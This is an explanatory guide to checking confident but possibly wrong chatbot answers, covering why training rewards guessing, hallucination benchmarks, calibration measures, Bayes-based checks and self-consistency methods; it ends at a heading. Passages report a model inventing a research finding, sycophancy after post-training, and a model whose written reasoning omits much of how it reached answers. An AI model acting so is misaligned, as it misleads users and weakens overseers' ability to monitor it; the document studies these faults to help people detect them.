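# Checking AI answers that sound confident but may be wrong

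## Why confident answers can be wrong, and what a check can show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations. Examples include invented references, wrong dates and made-up research findings. Hallucinations are worded like the true statements around them, so anyone who relies on the answers needs another way to tell which are right.

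Illingworth (2026) describes a typical case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written, and the summary reported a proof that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups. It did not look at memory or contain the 27% figure, and the summary also got its year wrong. A precise figure makes a claim seem checked, and a reader who did not know the paper would have had no reason to doubt this one. Illingworth adds that newer models do much better and have almost stopped inventing references. The usual fault now is a summary that goes further than its source, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause.

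The 27% was a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with no sign of doubt in its wording or in the model's measured certainty. Consistency doesn't guarantee that an answer is right either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks, according to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers shape those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further, often using people's ratings of its answers,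 so that it follows instructions and gives useful replies. The output is a plausible continuation of the text, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, contrasts with retrieving verified facts. Many chatbots can now also search the web, but the model still composes the answer in the same way.

The confident tone comes from the same process. Reference works and abstracts mostly state things without hedging, so a model is likely to answer a factual question that way too, whether or not its training text supports the particular detail. If the question is an obscure person's birthday, it is easy to predict that the answer will be a day and a month, but hard to predict which ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only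 if it knew. It gave 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Post-training can make tone an even less reliable sign of accuracy. The life-science guide warns that post-training makes models sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. A researcher who offers an interpretation and asks for criticism may therefore just get the interpretation back.

The probabilities inside the model do carry some information about truth. Calibration is the match between stated or measured confidence and how often answers given at that confidence are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred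 outputs. The reader of a chatbot's answer normally sees none of these numbers, only the sentence. (Measured confidence is still useful for deciding how much checking an answer needs.)

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offer the best-known explanation of why hallucinations arise and persist. A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

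Their account of pretraining starts from a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a statement and has to label it valid or erroneous, where half the examples are valid and half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones in this way will also put probability on false ones, and so will sometimes write them. The resulting bound is

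error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Both corrections are usually small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates against one right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. The factor of 2 makes sense in the extreme case: on facts it has no way to learn, a classifier is wrong half the time, while a model writing out a date is wrong nearly always.

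A model cannot learn a rule for classifying facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Spelling does follow patterns, and models rarely misspell. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, which would produce errors however advanced the algorithm. For such arbitrary facts, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models have little trouble with Einstein's birthday because it appears very often. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had derived an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

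Other errors come from how a model receives text. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, which contains many of them.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" when it should. Kalai and colleagues attribute its only partial success so far to how the field scores models on tests.

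Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best guess on some question has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing still scores higher on average if the chance is 3%, or 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 75%, the deduction is 3 points, and guessing breaks even at exactly a 75% chance of being right. The 30% guess now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving.

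Scoring only correct answers can hide large differences in how often models are wrong. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, but if each error loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking with no credit for admitting ignorance.

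The pretraining bound is a theorem, but the grading half of the argument depends on an empirical claim that developers tune their models to these scoreboards strongly enough to shape how the models behave. The mathematics in that half is trivial, as its authors say. The SimpleQA figures show that the scoreboards reward guessing, but not that they caused models to guess.

### How often current models guess

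Recent measurements suggest that developers have a good deal of control. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a benchmark of factual recall that does not penalize models for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in domains that include law, health and software engineering. It reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores.

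The firm's headline "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions a model got right and gives the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Subtracting the net score from the percentage right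 gives the percentage wrong, which a user might care about more. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong, or about 57% of the questions it did not get right.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
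| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |

*Approximate. The last column leaves out partial answers, and several entries come from the arithmetic just described.*

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly. Argon's answers are the most trustworthy, but it leaves about half the questions without a right answer. Size is not the deciding factor in the hallucination rate, since the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. That fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its Māori is.

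The benchmark consists of hard questions about specialised facts, so these percentages may not hold in everyday use. But even in the best column, some of the answers given are wrong, and a user cannot identify them just by reading.

### What a check is

A check is any procedure that takes an answer and either passes it or flags it, such as using a calculator, asking a second model or asking a colleague who knows the subject. It can pass a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or flag a right one, which is a false alarm. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Either rate is close to useless without the other, since a check can avoid all false acceptances by flagging everything, or all false alarms by passing everything.

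Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, roughly the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in the table, and a check flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Check passes | Check flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 answers that pass, 720 are right, so a pass raises the reader's confidence from 80% to about 92%. That is a useful gain, but one passed answer in 13 is still wrong. A flag doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since 80 of the 220 flagged answers, over a third, are right.

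Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result in a form easier to reuse. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. A right answer passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 90/30 = 3. The odds are then 12 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%.

The multiplier is a property of the check, but the chance that a passed answer is right depends just as much on the share of answers that were right before the check. On harder questions, where only half the answers are right, the same check gives a passed answer 3 to 1 odds of being right, or 75%. On easy questions, where 95% are right, a passed answer is right about 98% of the time, but nearly three in four flags are false alarms.

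Reducing false acceptances also raises the accuracy of passed answers far more than reducing false alarms does. If the check caught 90% of the wrong answers instead of 70%, the multiplier would go from 3 to 9 and 97% of the passed answers would be right. Eliminating every false alarm instead would raise that share to only 93%, though it would save whoever follows up the flags a lot of time.

A second check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 3 again only if it fails on different answers from the first. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. The false acceptance rate is also an average over the particular wrong answers used to test the check. A check that mainly catches clumsy mistakes, such as impossible dates, could catch 70% of the wrong answers in a test and still accept nearly every confident error.

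### When checking costs less than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, a person without a computer has to try one prime after another. Given the answer 89 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. With ordinary methods, the difference in effort between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get longer. A hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a completed grid only requires comparing it with the printed clues and confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the deduction for a 75% threshold as 2 points. Dividing 0.75 by 0.25 shows that it should be 3, and a reader can check this without following any of the theorems.

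The Is-It-Valid result also suggests that, in general, writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, because writing one implicitly requires judging every candidate. But this result concerns a model's error rates and does not show that a person can recognise a valid answer with little effort.

People often cannot check a long literature review thoroughly. Illingworth estimates that it takes two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. For a review with 200 cited claims, that comes to between about 7 and 33 hours. Finding one invented reference is enough to discredit the review, but even if every reference is genuine, it may have left out an important study. Checking for that properly means searching the literature again, which is most of the work of writing the review.

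A strategic forecast is harder to check. If a model gives a company's expansion a 70% chance of failing within five years, a checker can test the figures and reasoning now but may have to wait the full five years to learn whether it fails. Even then, one outcome is little evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate. Someone would have to collect many forecasts and wait for their outcomes to find out whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

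In practice, whether an answer can be checked depends on who is checking it and what they have available. For some answers, such as those to benchmark questions, a checker can compare the answer with an answer key, a trusted record of the correct answers. Others have no key within reach, but a person can check them with effort, as any reader of the poetry summary could have done by opening the paper and looking for the 27%. No one available can check the rest, because the evidence does not exist yet or the work would take more skill or time than they have. An answer can move from one group to another. The forecast will have a key after five years, and the poetry summary had one as soon as it reached the paper's author.

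The error rates in a Bayes calculation come most directly from questions with an answer key, because testers need to know which answers were wrong to count how many of them the check passed. Without a key, testers have to look for other evidence, such as contradictions between linked answers. Using the same error rates there assumes that the check works equally well. That assumption is weakest when the questions are harder than the ones used to test the check.

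## Deciding how much checking an answer needs

Nobody has time to check every AI answer thoroughly, and most answers don't need it. If a chatbot gets the year of a film wrong in a casual conversation, nothing much happens. If it gets the dose of a medicine wrong, someone may be hurt. So the work of checking starts with sorting answers by risk, and a simple expected-loss rule does this. Check an answer when

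chance of error × chance the check catches it × loss if it slips through > cost of checking

Suppose a small firm asks a chatbot for a filing deadline, and missing the deadline would cost $2,000. The firm estimates a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and its check catches 60% of wrong answers. The check therefore saves an average of $60 (0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000), so it is worth doing if it costs less than that in time and fees. Looking at the tax authority's website costs far less. Paying an accountant $150 isn't worth it, because even a check that caught every error would save an average of only $100 (0.05 × $2,000).

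A second check is worth less than the first. Once an answer has passed one check, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 2%, so it is worth spending only about $25 on another check that catches 60% of the remaining errors. The rule also leaves out false alarms. If a check flags 10% of right answers and each false alarm costs $50 to resolve, they add nearly $5 to the average cost of checking an answer.

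The user usually has a rough idea of the loss and the cost, but the chance of error is harder to estimate. The user can start with the error rate for the topic. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. With 36% in place of 5%, the rule justifies spending $432 instead of $60. But the error rate is the same for every answer on a topic, so the user needs some signal that comes with the individual answer to pick out the bad ones.

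### How to score a confidence signal

Because the rule depends on a probability, the ideal signal is calibrated. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. A tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gets seven of ten answers right at 90% confidence and six of ten right at 60%, the gaps are 20 points and 0 points, so the ECE is 10 points, or 0.10.

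A confidence signal can have a calibration error of 0 and still not help find wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that states the same confidence for every answer. If that confidence is 60% and 60% of the answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

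For this reason testers also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Take these five answers:

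| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

A right answer can be paired with a wrong one in six ways. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the sixth pair, the right answer has 70% confidence and the wrong one has 80%. The formula in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, so the model that always states 60% scores 0.5.

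AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Subtracting 30 points from all five confidences would leave it at 0.83, even though the numbers would mean something quite different. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as less useful for deployment for this reason.

The third tool is a curve that plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. A tester ranks the answers by confidence, accepts only the most confident ones, and calculates the share of those that are wrong. In the example, the error rate is 0% for the top two answers, 33% for the top three, 25% for the top four and 40% for all five. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a good signal as one whose curve is low and rises steadily. A useless signal gives a roughly flat line, because the answers it ranks highest are wrong as often as the rest.

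Whether a model's confidence must be calibrated or only rank answers well depends on the decision. An editor with fifty answers and one free afternoon only needs a good ranking, to start with the least confident answer. The firm with the filing deadline needs calibrated confidence to work out what a check is worth. If a model states 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time at that level, the firm will value the check at $60 when it is worth $240.

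### Wording and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from the wording of an AI answer whether it is right. Participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own token probabilities did better (0.75 to 0.78), so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' main error was overestimating how likely the model was to be right.

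In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers trusted answers more when the model said it was surer and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was.

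Readers seem able to use hedges if the hedges reflect the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's token probabilities. On those responses, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting errors. But they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, probably because most of them lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up.

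These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, so the exact scores may not carry over to everyday use. But the effect of length comes from readers, so there is no obvious reason for it to have gone away.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, runs a benchmark that puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day and scores the answers on five criteria, including whether they communicate uncertainty and stay consistent. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of testing. Staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the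 UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Someone who asks only once can't tell that the next day's answer might differ.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that, in a trial before the benchmark, models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact (2026) found that models gave misinformation about some of these claims even after the charity had published articles on them.

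Any confidence signal is especially unreliable when the answer may be outdated. A model may give a benefit rate with high confidence because that rate was correct in nearly all of its training text, but the government may have changed it since. For facts that change, it makes sense to assume a higher chance of error than the tone suggests.

### Stated percentages

Anyone can also ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each, and required an answer letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The questions included spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic and the wording of well-known books. A quarter were meant to be unknowable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026.

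The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. A human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

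| | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing, even though each got more than half the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the figure had little to do with whether its answer was right. It comes from the same company and generation as one of the two best models, so a familiar brand or a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. Newer models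 have since replaced the ones at the top of the table, and their calibration would need separate testing.

On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give 25% confidence, although their guesses were right far more often than that. This underconfidence leads to some unnecessary checking, but it is safer than overconfidence.

Ding got weaker results from GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, on 50 graduate-level science questions. The model's stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with being right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of error included zero. The ECE was 0.32. Eleven of the 50 cases had no usable percentage.

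Stated percentages also depend on how the prompt is phrased, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns. It adds that they mix up whether the model has any internal sense of its uncertainty with whether it puts that sense into words accurately. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that when the model gives the percentage determines what information it can reflect. A percentage stated before any reasoning can draw only on the question, while one stated afterwards can also draw on the worked solution. A user who wants to rely on these figures should ask for them in the same way each time, after the answer, and record how often answers rated 90%, for example, turn out to be right.

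### Token probabilities

Software can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities behind its wording. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the probability of each answer letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If the four letters have a combined probability of 0.50 and C accounts for 0.23 of that, the model's confidence in C is 46%. For short answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true", which researchers call P(True).

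Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, can read all of its token probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models often restrict these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, and people using an ordinary chatbot can't see them at all.

Steyvers and colleagues measured an AUROC of roughly 0.75, which is useful but far from decisive. Ignoring ties, it means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about a quarter of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found that their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had high calibration error. The models put too much of their probability on a single option.

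That fault is fairly easy to correct using questions with known answers. If answers given 99% confidence turn out to be right 85% of the time, the user can read 99% as 85%. The correction works only while new questions resemble the old ones, and it doesn't help a signal that ranks answers badly. On the same 50 science questions, Ding found a correlation of 0.19 for P(True), with an ECE of 0.39. Agreement among repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31, but with so few questions the differences could easily be chance. Combining the signals cut the ECE to 0.13 without improving the correlation.

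### Readings of internal activity

Token probabilities come at the end of a long computation, and researchers can also examine the earlier steps. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A researcher can record these for questions with known answers and train a small program, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell, who used a model's internal state to distinguish true statements from lies. Only the developer can probe a closed model this way, but anyone with the expertise and hardware can probe an open one.

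Developers also want to use internal readings for safety monitoring. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. These techniques are meant to catch unwanted behaviour, so this work does not show how well internal readings detect factual errors.

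Such monitoring has become more urgent because a model's written reasoning may now reveal less about how it reached its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reader who checks the written steps for signs of doubt may find a tidy argument that omits much of the model's reasoning.

### When a confidence signal can save work

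Relying on a well-calibrated confidence signal can still be better than checking everything. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI-written product descriptions. Checking one costs $10 and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $200. By the expected-loss rule, a check is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 10 / (0.6 × 200), or about 8%.

Suppose the signal splits the descriptions into 700 with a 3% chance of error and 300 with a 25% chance. Checking the 300 costs $3,000 and catches about 45 errors, which saves $9,000. Checking the other 700 would cost $7,000 and catch about 13 more, which would save only about $2,500. The company is better off leaving those 700 unchecked, even though about 21 of them are wrong.

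The case for skipping the 700 confident descriptions depends on the 3% error rate being accurate. If the model is overconfident and 15% of them are wrong, checking them would catch 63 errors and save $12,600, so skipping them would be a mistake. The company can test the rate by checking a random 100 of these descriptions. It can expect to catch about 2 errors if the true rate is 3% and about 9 if it is 15%. Repeating this test whenever the model or the type of question changes would show whether the model's confidence is still a reliable guide to which descriptions need checking.

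The model's confidence matters less as the stakes rise. If an error would cost $1 million, even a 1% chance of one justifies spending up to $6,000 on a check that catches 60% of errors, so most checks are worth doing however confident the model is.

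## Asking the same model several times

Anyone can get a signal of a chatbot's confidence, without seeing token probabilities, by asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes. A model with no firm basis for an answer often gives a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Researchers call the share of answers that match the most common one "self-consistency". Asking repeatedly exposes many errors, but not those the model makes every time.

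### How to repeat a question

Each attempt should start in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off. Within one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, so that answer influences the second.

It also helps to let each attempt run to the end. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted a model at intervals while it worked on a maths problem and asked for its current answer. When three answers in a row first agreed, they were right only 50.5% of the time, but the same attempts were right 90.7% of the time when they ran to the end. Early answers also depended heavily on how the request was phrased. Two phrasings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of an attempt, compared with 16% in the final third.

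Five to ten attempts are enough for most purposes. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, three attempts will all agree by chance 25% of the time, five about 6% of the time, and ten 0.2% of the time.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model's tokens are picked. At 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the answers are nearly identical and repeating the question is pointless. Ordinary chatbots rarely let users change the temperature, but software that calls a model directly often can. Repeating a question is a harder test at a higher temperature. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models general-knowledge questions ten times each and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3,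 the small model Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of the questions, and 81% of its consistent answers were right. At 1.0 it was consistent on only 11%, but 94% of those answers were right. *HACK* (2025) similarly found more false answers that looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

Rewording the question for some of the attempts is worthwhile, as long as the new version keeps the meaning and adds no hints. For example, "In what year did the bridge open?" could become "What was the bridge's opening year?" Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question is also worthwhile.

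The next step is to group the answers by meaning. The usual rule is that two answers belong together if each implies the other. "1931" and "It opened in 1931" go in one group. "The early 1930s" goes in another, because it follows from "1931" but doesn't imply it. With long answers, it's better to compare individual claims, since ten summaries can match in everything except one date.

What to do next depends on the level of agreement:

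| Matching answers out of ten | What to do |
|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | Treat the answer as stable but unverified. Check it against an outside source if an error would be costly. |
| 6 to 8 | Find the point on which the answers differ and look that point up. |
| 5 or fewer | Treat the question as unanswered and go to another source. |

The cut-off of nine comes from Pinhanez and colleagues. A model equally likely to give either of two answers would reach it only about 2% of the time. The cut-off between the lower two rows is a rule of thumb.

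### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Wang and co-authors introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a way to make models more accurate. They had a model work through the same problem several times and took the most common final answer. A hard problem often has several valid routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, so a vote should favour the right answer.

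Other researchers soon used the same idea to detect errors, as Sethi (2026) recounts in *Consistency Is Not Correction*. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and co-authors published in 2023, looks for disagreements between several generated texts and needs no reference text. In the same year, Kuhn and co-authors proposed counting answers by meaning instead of exact wording. Farquhar and co-authors developed this into a hallucination detector in a 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy.

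Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose that seven of ten answers say the bridge opened in 1931, two say 1932 and one says 1934. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in units called nats. If all ten answers say 1931, the only share is 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the entropy is 0.

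| Split of ten answers | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

The second and third rows have the same self-consistency, but the third has higher entropy because its minority answers are more scattered. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), for example, gives 1.92 bits for the five answers D, A, B, D and C, which is 1.33 nats.

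The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the ten answers of 1931 still have an entropy of 0 if the bridge opened in 1932. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that Farquhar and co-authors treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem from the one they were trying to solve. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Models pick up these misconceptions from people and repeat them consistently. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and right answers 0.060, both close to 0.

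### When wrong answers scatter and when they pile up

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. On the first, the other 60% is spread over twenty wrong answers at 3% each. The right answer will usually be the most common one, and a wrong answer will almost never reach high agreement. On the second, the whole 60% falls on one popular misconception. The misconception will usually win a vote, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

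*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 64 times. Compared with taking a single answer, voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions were large. Even when at least 75% of the samples agreed, the answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, which is little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

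Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out how much agreement would be enough to prove an answer right. Let p be the model's probability of giving the right answer and b its probability of giving the most popular wrong one. Suppose the wrong answers are spread over at least L alternatives, in the sense that no single one takes more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. Then

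b ≤ (1 − p)/L ≤ 1/L

If the top answer is wrong, its share is b, which can't be more than 1/L. An answer with a share above 1/L must therefore be right. This threshold is one half when L is 2 and one third when L is 3. When L is 1, a single wrong answer may take all the wrong probability, so the threshold is 100%. No share can exceed that, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that an answer is right.

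The theorem is correct but hard to use. Finding L for a question requires knowing the right answer, so a tester has to measure it on questions with an answer key and assume that it carries over to others. The theorem also concerns the model's underlying probabilities, and a small sample tends to overstate the top one. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will take about 62% of ten samples on average. Finally, L seems to be low in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three models that read charts, and looked at the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Since these are medians, about half of the errors were more concentrated still and would need a higher threshold. (The paper's own limitations section still describes L as unmeasured, so these figures are best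 read as provisional.)

### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

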